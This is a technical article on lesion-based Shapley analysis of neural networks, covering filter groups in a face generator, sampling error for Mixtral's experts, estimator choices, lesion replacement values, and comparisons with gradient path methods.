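At the hair pixel, A adds 0.4 in either order and B adds nothing. At the mouth pixel, A adds 0.2 if it comes first and subtracts 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0. B adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. A's Shapley Mode is therefore (0.4, 0) and B's is (0, 0.4).

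A also affects the mouth, although these values seem to show A drawing only the hair and B only the mouth. Removing A from the intact generator would brighten the mouth from 0.4 to 0.6. Single ablation would show this effect, giving A (0.4, −0.2) and B (0, 0.2), but its values for the mouth pixel add up to 0 instead of 0.4. A blank area in a Shapley Mode can therefore mean either that a filter does nothing there or that its effects in different coalitions cancel out.

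Storing results for every pixel takes a lot of memory. At 64 by 64 pixels, one filter's Shapley Mode holds 32 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 393,216 numbers. The full result for 1,987 filters holds about 781 million, which take up 6.3 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. At 128 by 128 pixels, the full result would hold 3.1 billion numbers and take up 25 gigabytes, more than many laptops can hold in memory.

Storing every ordering separately would multiply this memory use by the number of orderings, which the preprint doesn't give for the face generator. With 1,000 orderings at the larger size, it would take 25 terabytes. msapy avoids this by keeping a running average by default, but the average doesn't show how uncertain each pixel's value is. Also keeping a running total of the squared contributions would show that uncertainty and only double the memory needed for the average.

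### From facial features to edges

The Shapley Modes changed with depth. Filters in the early layers shaped large facial features, while those in the late layers shaped texture and edges. The last three filters produced the colour channels of the final image.

The result for the last three filters follows from the design, because a generator of colour pictures needs an output each for red, green and blue. It is therefore a useful check on the analysis but not a discovery. Each of these filters is also a bottleneck for its colour, like the entrance unit in the earlier example. If the effects of the other filters simply added together, these three out of 1,987 would receive half the credit, whatever the network had learned.

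Dixit and colleagues call the layer order an inverted hierarchy because it reverses the simple-to-complex progression of patterns in image classifiers such as Inception-v3. A generator starts with a compact description and has to end with pixels, so it makes sense that its details come last.

The two orders aren't exact mirror images, though. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared a scene classifier with a generator of kitchen pictures. They measured how closely the area where each filter was most active matched objects that a separate program had outlined. In the classifier, filters that matched objects were most common in the last convolutional layer. In the generator, they were most common in layer 5 of 15, rather than in the first layer, where an exact mirror image would have them.

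Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found in *GAN Dissection* that almost none of the first-layer filters in a living-room generator matched an object. Layers 4 to 7 had many filters that matched objects and their parts, and filters from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. The late-layer results agree with those for the face generator. The early layers are harder to compare because these studies measured where filters were active, and a filter can affect a large part of a face even if its activity doesn't follow the outline of anything.

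Some of the order would probably appear in an untrained generator. The first maps in a DCGAN are 4 by 4, so changing one cell affects a large block of the final picture, while a filter near the end can alter details a few pixels wide. Running the same analysis on an untrained generator would show how much of the order comes from training. Large patches and fine textures could appear without training, but recognisable eyes or mouths shouldn't.

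### Sorting filters into groups

Dixit and colleagues compared the filters' Shapley Modes to find filters that work on the same feature. They first tried k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups, each centered on the average of its members. They also tried t-SNE, which reduces data to a few dimensions, and DBSCAN, which finds dense clusters. None of these gave satisfactory groups. One likely difficulty with k-means is that it compares the values directly, so two filters with the same pattern can be far apart if one has a much stronger effect.

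Correlation ignores that difference in strength. The method they settled on calculates the Pearson correlation between every pair of Shapley Modes and removes its sign, so a correlation of −0.8 counts as 0.8. The filters then form a network in which these values are the strengths of the links. The Louvain method divides the network into communities by looking for a high value of modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

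Here A_ij is the strength of the link between filters i and j, k_i is the sum of filter i's link strengths, and m is the sum of all link strengths. The last factor is 1 if the two filters are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Modularity is high when links within groups are stronger than expected from the filters' total link strengths. The algorithm moves one filter at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and starts again.

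The Louvain algorithm doesn't need the number of groups in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how many features a generator has. But it usually divides a network of random links into groups too, so finding groups isn't evidence that the generator is organised that way. That evidence has to come from lesions or from repeating the analysis.

### What happens when correlations lose their sign

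Removing the sign of the correlation can put filters with opposite effects in the same group. Suppose filter P brightens the hair by 0.3 and filter Q darkens it by 0.3. Their correlation of −1 becomes 1, so they appear to have matching effects. If their effects add up, lesioning either one changes the hair, but lesioning both leaves it unchanged. Lesioning the group could then miss an effect that lesioning a single filter would reveal.

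P and Q could still reasonably be kept together, because both help determine hair colour. That grouping would suit someone looking for everything involved in drawing hair, but someone trying to remove blond hair would want only the filters that push towards blond.

Unsigned correlations can also link filters that affect separate areas. Suppose one filter evenly brightens the background, which covers 40% of each picture, and another evenly brightens the face, which covers 30%. The two filters affect no pixels in common, so their correlation is −0.53. Dropping the sign makes this look like a fairly strong link. The problem is smaller for features that take up little of the picture, such as teeth.

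Standard Louvain needs non-negative links, so the correlations needed adjusting. A simple alternative would have been to set negative correlations to zero, which keeps only links between filters that push the same pixels in the same direction. Comparing the groups from both versions would show how much the choice matters, without new lesion experiments.

### Removing hair colours and teeth

Dixit and colleagues then lesioned whole groups and looked at the faces. Their four examples are groups for brown hair, for blond hair, for teeth, and for both eyes and teeth.

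The separation of brown from blond hair is interesting because both occupy the same part of a picture, so a map averaged over many faces could easily mix them up. The Shapley Modes keep all 32 faces and all three colours separate, which makes it possible to distinguish filters that affect the blond people in the batch from those that affect the others. However, a group for blond hair may depend on only a handful of faces.

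The group for eyes and teeth doesn't correspond to one facial feature. Perhaps its filters draw small white areas, which both eyes and teeth have. If so, they should also affect white collars or earrings, which would be easy to check. Or they may respond to smiling, which changes the eyes as well as the mouth.

With the teeth group lesioned, the faces had closed-lip smiles instead of a gap where the teeth had been. The rest of the generator may compensate for the missing teeth signal by drawing a smile that doesn't show teeth, but Dixit and colleagues didn't test what causes the lips to close.

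Earlier work makes compensation plausible. Radford and colleagues removed 200 feature maps associated with windows from their bedroom generator, and it mostly drew other objects in place of windows. When Bau and colleagues removed tree filters from a generator of church scenes, it filled in parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

But a simpler possible explanation for the teeth is that the lesion only makes a white strip darker and redder, so that it could pass for closed lips although nothing else in the face has changed. Measuring the positions of the lips before and after the lesion would help distinguish this from compensation. Compensation should move the lips together, while a change of colour would leave their outer edges where they were.

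### What the pictures leave open

The preprint quantifies the contributions and correlations, but its evidence that the groups control particular features is mostly selected pictures. These show that a lesion can have a specific effect, but not how often it does or how much else in the face changes. The preprint also doesn't give the number of groups or their sizes. Size matters because getting rid of teeth by removing 20 filters would be much more impressive than doing it by removing 300.

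*GAN Dissection* shows how to measure this. For each type of object in a network that generates pictures of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues lesioned 20 of the 512 filters in one layer and calculated the share of the object's pixels that disappeared across 1,000 pictures. Most of the pixels for people, curtains and windows disappeared, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser, a difference that might not have been visible in a few selected pictures.

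They also used random lesions as a control when removing filters that caused visible flaws. Removing 20 such filters improved a standard measure of realism (lower is better) from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random filters left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random lesions.

A similar test for the face generator could lesion the teeth group and count visible teeth in 1,000 new faces. It could then repeat the count after lesioning random groups with the same number of filters from each layer. The test should also measure changes outside the mouth, since a lesion that ruins the whole face would remove the teeth too.

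Grouping filters by their effects needs no labelled features, so it can find groups that nobody thought to look for, such as the one for eyes and teeth. This is a clear advantage over *GAN Dissection*, which relies on a program that already recognises windows and trees. However, someone still has to look at the pictures and decide what each group does.

### Groups from changing one channel at a time

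Dixit and colleagues don't compare their groups with groups found by single ablation, so their study can't show whether they needed to lesion many filters at once. An earlier study suggests that simpler experiments can find some of the same structure. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues analysed three face generators trained on CelebA by changing one channel (the output of one filter) at a time.

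They replaced the channel's activity with its activity while the network was generating another face, rather than setting it to zero, and recorded how much each pixel changed. Averaging the absolute changes over many pairs of faces gave a map of where the channel had an effect. They smoothed these maps, kept the strongest quarter of each, and grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the maps down into a few shared patterns.

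In two of the generators, this gave one group each for the background, the face and the hair. Swapping a whole group between two faces transferred the matching feature and left the rest of the picture largely intact. In the third generator, whose training photographs were cropped more tightly, one group controlled the hair and the other two controlled different aspects of the face. For this generator, the researchers had to swap channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect.

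Besserve and colleagues also tested whether the groups were stable. They repeatedly grouped two overlapping parts of the data and checked whether the channels in both parts ended up in the same groups. With three groups, more than 90% did, but agreement fell considerably with four. Their method was also more stable than k-means, which didn't work well for Dixit and colleagues either.

The later study's groups are finer, with separate groups for teeth and for two colours of hair. MSA may be the reason, but keeping the faces and colours separate could also explain it. Besserve and colleagues averaged over faces and colours, so their maps could hardly distinguish blond hair from brown. They also took absolute values because a channel can brighten one face and darken another. The Shapley Modes already separate those changes, so this reason for removing signs applies less to them.

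Single ablation of the face generator would take 1,988 runs, while MSA with 1,000 orderings would need nearly two million. Single ablation would also give a map for each filter, in the same shape as MSA's maps. Applying the same correlation and Louvain steps to those maps would show whether the groups for teeth and hair appear without MSA.

Louvain also puts each filter in only one group, which may not suit a generator where the same filter helps draw several features. Melander and colleagues used a method on image classifiers that lets a channel belong to several groups. A similar method could show whether the teeth group and the eyes-and-teeth group are really separate.

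## Sampling error, computing cost and the choice of lesion

The Space Invaders analysis ranked 51 connections and the Mixtral analysis ranked 256 experts, but both used 1,000 orderings. Whether 1,000 is enough depends on how much a unit's marginal contribution varies between orderings. If that contribution has a standard deviation of σ, a Shapley value estimated from m orderings has a standard error of σ/√m.

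### How far 1,000 orderings go

Dixit and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.8% for the intact Mixtral. If accuracy is zero with every expert lesioned, the experts' Shapley values sum to about 0.88 and average 0.0034. If the experts' marginal contributions vary as much as in the msapy example, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.0016, nearly half the average.

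Comparing two experts is harder still, because both estimates contain errors. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.0022, so they need to be roughly 0.0044 apart for their order to be trustworthy, which is more than the average expert's value. The analysis can easily identify an expert with a value of 0.16, but the order in the middle of the ranking is unreliable.

The assumed spread of 0.05 may be too high. If accuracy never falls when an expert returns, the spread for a typical expert can't exceed 0.88/√256, or 0.055, and it reaches that only if a single expert restores all the accuracy in each ordering. If accuracy returns in jumps of 0.1 instead, the spread is about 0.02 and the standard error about 0.0006. But scores on small tasks also fluctuate by chance as experts return, which increases the spread.

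A simple way to check whether the ranking is reliable is to split the 1,000 orderings into two halves, rank the experts separately from each half, and see how well the rankings agree. This needs no new lesion experiments. Fixing an unreliable ranking would take much longer, because halving the error requires four times as many orderings, which for Mixtral means 36 days instead of nine.

### Better ways to choose orderings

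A random sample of orderings can contain near-duplicates and leave gaps elsewhere. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, looked for sets of orderings that cover the possibilities more evenly. An ordering of n units still takes n + 1 runs, so the only extra time is spent choosing the orderings.

The simplest method uses each ordering twice, forwards and backwards. With two redundant units, one ordering gives 1 to the first unit and 0 to the second, while the forward and backward orderings together give each unit exactly 1/2. In fact, one such pair gives exact Shapley values for any network whose units interact only two at a time. A unit's contribution is then its effect alone plus its interactions with the units already restored. Across the two orderings, every other unit comes before it exactly once, so the average is

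$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}.$$

This rule fails when three or more units interact. If a network works only when three particular units are all intact, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the one in the middle of the ordering gets 0 in both directions.

Mitchell and colleagues also developed a method called orthogonal spherical codes, which produces larger sets of well-separated orderings:

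1. It draws random directions that are all at right angles to one another, and adds the opposite of each.
2. It converts each direction into a list of numbers, one for each unit.
3. It sorts the units by their numbers to get an ordering.

A full set for n units has 2(n − 1) orderings, which is 510 for Mixtral's 256 experts. Opposite directions give reversed orderings, while perpendicular directions give orderings that agree on the order of roughly a quarter to three quarters of all pairs of units. The estimates remain unbiased, and in every test Mitchell and colleagues ran, they were more accurate than those from plain sampling or reversed pairs.

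Kernel herding instead picks orderings one at a time, each time drawing several random candidates and keeping the one least similar to the orderings already chosen. Under certain conditions its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m, so four times as many orderings would cut the error to a quarter instead of a half. The comparisons take longer as the sample grows, but this hardly matters when each run of the network takes seconds.

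These methods were designed for the input features of a model and may help less with lesioned networks. A network that collapses after losing a tenth of its units has strong interactions among many units, and pairing each permutation with its reverse doesn't cancel the sampling error they cause. Dixit and colleagues list better permutation sampling as a future addition to msapy, so a direct comparison may become easy to run.

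### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, samples individual coalitions instead of orderings and fits a weighted regression to their values. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares it with permutation sampling in a test with ten features, pairing each sample with its opposite in both methods. Permutation sampling had a much smaller error per sample, but each of its samples takes 20 runs of the model. A KernelSHAP sample takes two, so the same number of runs gives ten times as many samples. The paper recommends KernelSHAP when running the model takes most of the computing time, as it usually does in MSA.

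Using every run to estimate every unit's Shapley value can make the estimates worse, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains. The error of such an estimator depends on the coalition values themselves, which might be 0.8, whereas the error of ordinary sampling depends on the differences in value between neighbouring coalitions, which might be 0.003.

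The paper solves this by first fitting a model to the coalition values. Shapley values are additive, so the network's Shapley values equal those of the fitted model plus those of its errors. If the fit is good, sampling only has to estimate a small remainder. Kaufman and colleagues also used a fitted model in 2005, to predict the results of lesion experiments that nobody had done, but they had no way to correct its errors with further experiments.

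*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) changes KernelSHAP so that it never draws the same coalition twice. The error falls to zero once the sample contains every coalition, and standard statistical methods for finite populations can estimate the error before that point. This could help with ten units, but with 256 experts, repeated coalitions are too rare for the change to make much difference.

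None of these estimators can compensate for a badly chosen score or lesion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the similar point that, for input features, the best estimator depends on how the researcher defines the coalition value.

### How cost grows with smaller units

The computing time for an MSA is roughly the number of orderings multiplied by the number of units, the number of test items and the time per item. Mixtral's nine tasks had up to 195 items in total (90 sums, 75 sentences and 30 countries), so testing 256,000 configurations required up to about 50 million answers.

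Doubling the number of units doubles the runs in each ordering. It also halves the average value, so the errors have to shrink to keep the ranking equally reliable. If performance still returns in jumps of about the same size, this takes twice as many orderings, and the total number of runs quadruples. Going from Mixtral's 32 expert stages to its 256 experts would therefore take about 64 times as many runs.

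Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of test items, but Ghorbani and Zou's approach covers more items with less computation. They draw a new batch of images for each ordering, so their averages cover many images as well as many orderings. With a fixed set of 30 questions, adding orderings cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Changing the batch rules out reusing stored coalition values, but with hundreds of units the same coalition rarely recurs, so little reuse is lost.

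Larger units require less computation but change the result. Liu and colleagues measured this change in their MNIST network, which has over a billion paths from an input pixel through one neuron in each layer to an output. Half of the output came from less than 0.1% of the paths, about 1% of the connections between two layers, or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. The same network can therefore look extremely or only moderately concentrated, depending on the unit.

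Grouping can also hide redundancy between filters. If two filters can replace each other, lesioning them as a unit removes both, so the result can't show that either one alone would have been enough.

### Networks that nobody would use

About half of the weight in a Shapley value goes to networks that are missing more than half of their other units. The later layers were never trained on the signals they receive in such networks. Liu and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that replace a signal in one large step, because this can push a network outside its normal operating range. The problem is severe in Inception-v3, where Ghorbani and Zou stop each ordering early to avoid using most of their runs on broken networks.

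The reply is that a unit with backups makes a difference only when the backups are missing. A formula by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which Mitchell and colleagues also use for sampling, shows how much damage this takes:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$$

Here e_i(q) is unit i's average contribution when each of the other units is intact with probability q. Single ablation measures only e_i(1). Suppose a network scores 1 if at least one of k interchangeable units is intact, and 0 otherwise. Each of these units then contributes only when the other k − 1 are all removed, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(k−1).

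| Interchangeable units | Single ablation | Others missing 10% of the time | Others missing 50% of the time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Lesioning only a few units at a time can reveal the contribution of a unit with one backup, but a unit with four backups would almost always look useless. Lesioning many units at once makes the coalitions unrealistic, but it also reveals this kind of redundancy.

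Reporting e_i(q) at several levels of damage would be more informative than reporting only the average. An ordinary MSA already produces the data, because a unit's position in an ordering determines how many of the others are intact. A large contribution near q = 1 means the working network depends on the unit. If the contribution appears only at lower values of q, the unit may be a backup, or it may just delay the collapse of a failing network.

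### Zero, mean or a borrowed value

A lesion has to replace a unit's output with some value. Dixit and colleagues use zero, and Ghorbani and Zou use the mean. A third option is resampling, which uses the unit's output on another input. Besserve and colleagues did this by swapping channels between faces, and Saurez and colleagues by using activations from a contrasting prompt.

Two small classifiers show how much the choice of lesion can matter. Both sort images into two equally common classes and get every image right when intact.

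- In the first, neuron A always outputs 5, and neuron B outputs 2 for one class and 0 for the other. The network chooses the first class if A + B is greater than 6.
- In the second, both neurons output +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The network chooses the first class if A + B/2 is positive.

| Shapley values of A and B, in points of accuracy | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 25 and 25 | 0 and 50 | 0 and 50 |
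| Second classifier | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 0 |

In the first classifier, A carries no information about the image, but setting A to zero keeps the sum from ever reaching the threshold. This lesion therefore gives A half the credit because it supplies a constant. Replacing A with its mean preserves that constant, so A gets no credit.

In the second classifier, B can replace A when A's output is set to zero, which is also A's mean. Resampling instead gives A its value from a random image. That value is wrong half the time and outweighs B, so B can no longer act as a backup. Setting a unit to zero or its mean shows what happens when the unit is silent or uninformative, while resampling shows what happens when it is misleading.

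Resampling has the advantage that the unit always outputs a value it could really have. The mean may be a value that never occurs, such as 1 for neuron B in the first classifier. But resampling can still produce unrealistic combinations of outputs, and the random choice of replacement adds noise to every score.

The best evidence on replacement values comes from input features rather than internal units. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, measured how many of the effects of masked pixels survived the masking and how many new effects it created. Lower numbers in this table mean that the replacement removed the pixels' effects more cleanly:

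| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the remaining pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean was much better than zero on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. The learned values were best on both datasets. This is unsurprising because Ren and colleagues trained them to remove existing effects without adding new ones, which is what the table measures.

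Ren and colleagues also show that replacement values can change the order and even the sign of Shapley values. Their example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), with p = 3, q = 4 and a positive w. If the replacements are 2 for p and 3 for q, either one sets the product to zero, and p and q each get a Shapley value of w/2. If both replacements are 1, p gets −w and q gets 0.

Liu and colleagues got more stable results with a method that starts from a baseline image and follows gradients instead of lesioning units. When they changed the baseline from black to grey, white or the average MNIST image, the lists of the strongest paths, out of 16,384 leading from one neuron, generally overlapped by more than 80%. Nearly every path kept its sign on most images, but almost all of them changed sign on a few.

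Each of the MSA studies used only one kind of lesion, so they don't show how much the choice of lesion affected their rankings. The digit classifiers would be a good place to test this. A complete analysis of the 32-neuron network in the msapy notebook could take only minutes, so it would be easy to run with all three replacements.

### What an average leaves out

Two neurons can have the same Shapley value for different reasons. Suppose one adds 2 points to every coalition, while another adds 20 points to a tenth of them and nothing to the rest. Both average 2 points, as does a third neuron that adds 12 points half of the time and subtracts 8 the other half. Publishing the spread of each neuron's contributions next to the average would distinguish them. Unlike the standard error, this spread doesn't shrink as the number of orderings grows, because it describes the neuron rather than the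 precision of the estimate.

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of spread for the 100 strongest paths through one neuron in the first hidden layer of their MNIST network. They tested each path with the rest of the network intact and in 3,000 other contexts, in which they set each of the layer's other 127 neurons to its baseline value with a probability of 10%, 25% or 50%. Changing the context often changed a path's effect far more than switching between lesions and gradients did.

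Even the full range of a unit's effects doesn't explain how the unit works, because positive and negative paths can cancel out inside the network. To see how common this is, Liu and colleagues calculated the ratio of the total size of each neuron's positive and negative effects to its net effect. This ratio roughly tripled when they split the effects among a neuron's paths rather than just its outgoing connections, and the pattern was the same in three networks trained from different random seeds.

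### Complete Path Contribution

The gradient method that Liu and colleagues use is called Complete Path Contribution. It changes the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. At each step it multiplies the sensitivities along a path, which shows how much a small change at the start of the path alters the output through that path alone. Adding up the steps gives the path's contribution:

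$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here A_0 is the path's input pixel, A_1 to A_{L−1} are its neurons, A_L is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The path contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and the baseline. A neuron's contribution is the sum over its paths, and a layer's is the sum over its neurons. Shapley values don't have this property, as the example with two layers of experts showed.

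Liu and colleagues use a toy network that computes a + b − ab to compare the method with lesions. Inputs a and b each have a direct path to the output and another path through the product. "Remove one" replaces one path's signal with its baseline of zero and leaves the others intact, as in single ablation. "Keep one" sets all the other paths to zero and measures the effect of the one that remains.

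| Path | Path contribution | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, direct | a | a | a | a |
| b, direct | b | b | b | b |
| a, through the product | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b, through the product | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| Sum | a + b − ab | a + b − 2ab | a + b | a + b − ab |

If a and b are both 1, the output is 1. The remove-one effects add up to 0, because cutting either path into the product removes the whole product, so the sum includes that loss twice. The keep-one effects add up to 2, because the product is zero when only one of its paths is active. The path contributions and Shapley values both add up to 1.

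The two methods agree here because the output is multilinear, meaning it is a straight-line function of each path's signal when the other signals stay fixed. Holding all the other signals at half strength therefore has the same effect as switching each one on half the time, so raising all the signals together gives the same average as Owen's formula. Removing one path at a time agrees with both methods only if the network is fully linear.

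Most networks don't meet either condition. For example, a neuron might output a + b − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. Neither input has any effect alone, so the Shapley value splits the output of 0.5 into 0.25 each. If both inputs rise from zero in proportion, the output stays at 0 until they reach two thirds of their final values. Over the last third, a rises twice as much as b, so a gets 0.33 and b gets 0.17.

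The MNIST network has many neurons like this, so agreement there has to be shown by experiments. The path contributions closely matched the effects of replacing paths in the 3,001 contexts. When Liu and colleagues replaced many paths at once, the contributions also predicted the combined effect well. But they tested the paths of only one neuron, and never set more than about half of the other neurons in its layer to baseline. The results are good evidence for lightly and moderately damaged networks, but they don't show that the method would reproduce an MSA that extends to a fully lesioned network.

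Calculating one neuron's contribution takes one backward pass per integration step, and Liu and colleagues used 64 steps for their main MNIST example. Finding the strongest individual paths is harder because there are so many paths to search. A search algorithm found the top 100,000 of about 10^28 paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop, but used up to 80 gigabytes of memory. For GPT-2 small, an early language model, storing the sensitivities between just two layers would take 2.5 terabytes. Analyzing every path in a model like Mixtral is therefore not yet feasible.

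### Contribution decomposition on ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues avoid the problem of counting paths by measuring whole channels. As described earlier, their method, contribution decomposition, uses Integrated Gradients to measure the channels' contributions and a small network to sort the channels into groups. In ResNet-50 they used only ten integration steps.

The first stage took 4.1 hours for 50,000 images and 16 layers on a single graphics processor. A rougher version, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, took 1.3 hours. Training the small network added three to seven minutes per layer. For one layer with 1,024 channels, an MSA with 1,000 orderings would need about a million forward passes per image, while ten integration steps need about ten forward and ten backward passes.

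Contributions became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, channels with large positive effects in some parts of an image tended to have large negative effects in others. This relationship weakened in later layers. A Shapley value for accuracy would combine these positive and negative effects into one number.

Melander and colleagues removed the channels in a group, and also tried keeping only those channels. With only the group for black widow spiders, the network could accurately recognise that class and no other. Keeping only one group tests whether it is sufficient for recognising a class, whereas removing it tests whether it is necessary. If a class has two interchangeable groups, removing one does no harm, even though either is sufficient on its own.

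The results are harder to interpret in a vision transformer because skip connections carry information around each block. Removing an entire attention stage, or the stage after it, lowered performance by only about 10%, so the contributions within either stage can't account for the whole output.

The first stage can also run on language models. On Gemma-3n, which has 5.4 billion parameters, it took about eight seconds for a 128-token input. At that speed, 195 short prompts would take about 26 minutes. This isn't a fair comparison with Mixtral's nine days, because the models and hardware differ and Melander and colleagues only timed the calculation. They haven't tested whether the contributions identify important parts of a language model.

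### Do gradients find the same units?

In the most direct comparison, an older test on Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with neuron conductance, which is the same quantity as a neuron's total path contribution. Removing the filters chosen by Shapley value did more damage than removing those chosen by conductance, both to overall accuracy and to performance on the carousel class.

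Shapley values also did better than conductance in an experiment on adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that the network mislabels it. The score was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 filters with the highest Shapley values cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. Getting the same protection with conductance required removing 20 filters, and accuracy fell to 53.2%. Neither repair is a real defence, since an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack.

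Part of this gap may come from the score rather than the method. MSA can use any score, including accuracy or an attack's success rate, but gradient methods only work with scores that change smoothly. Accuracy stays constant under most small changes and jumps when an answer flips, so gradient methods have to use a substitute, such as the strength of the network's answer. Mixtral's router poses a similar problem, because gradients don't capture what would happen if it picked a different expert.

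Gradients could still greatly reduce the number of lesion experiments by producing a shortlist of filters. An MSA of 30 shortlisted filters, with all the others left intact, takes about 30,000 runs at 1,000 orderings, compared with roughly 4.5 million for the full Inception-v3 analysis. It would also keep more than 99% of the filters intact in every coalition. However, a gradient-based shortlist may omit a filter because its backups mask its contribution, and MSA can't measure the contribution of a filter that isn't on the list.
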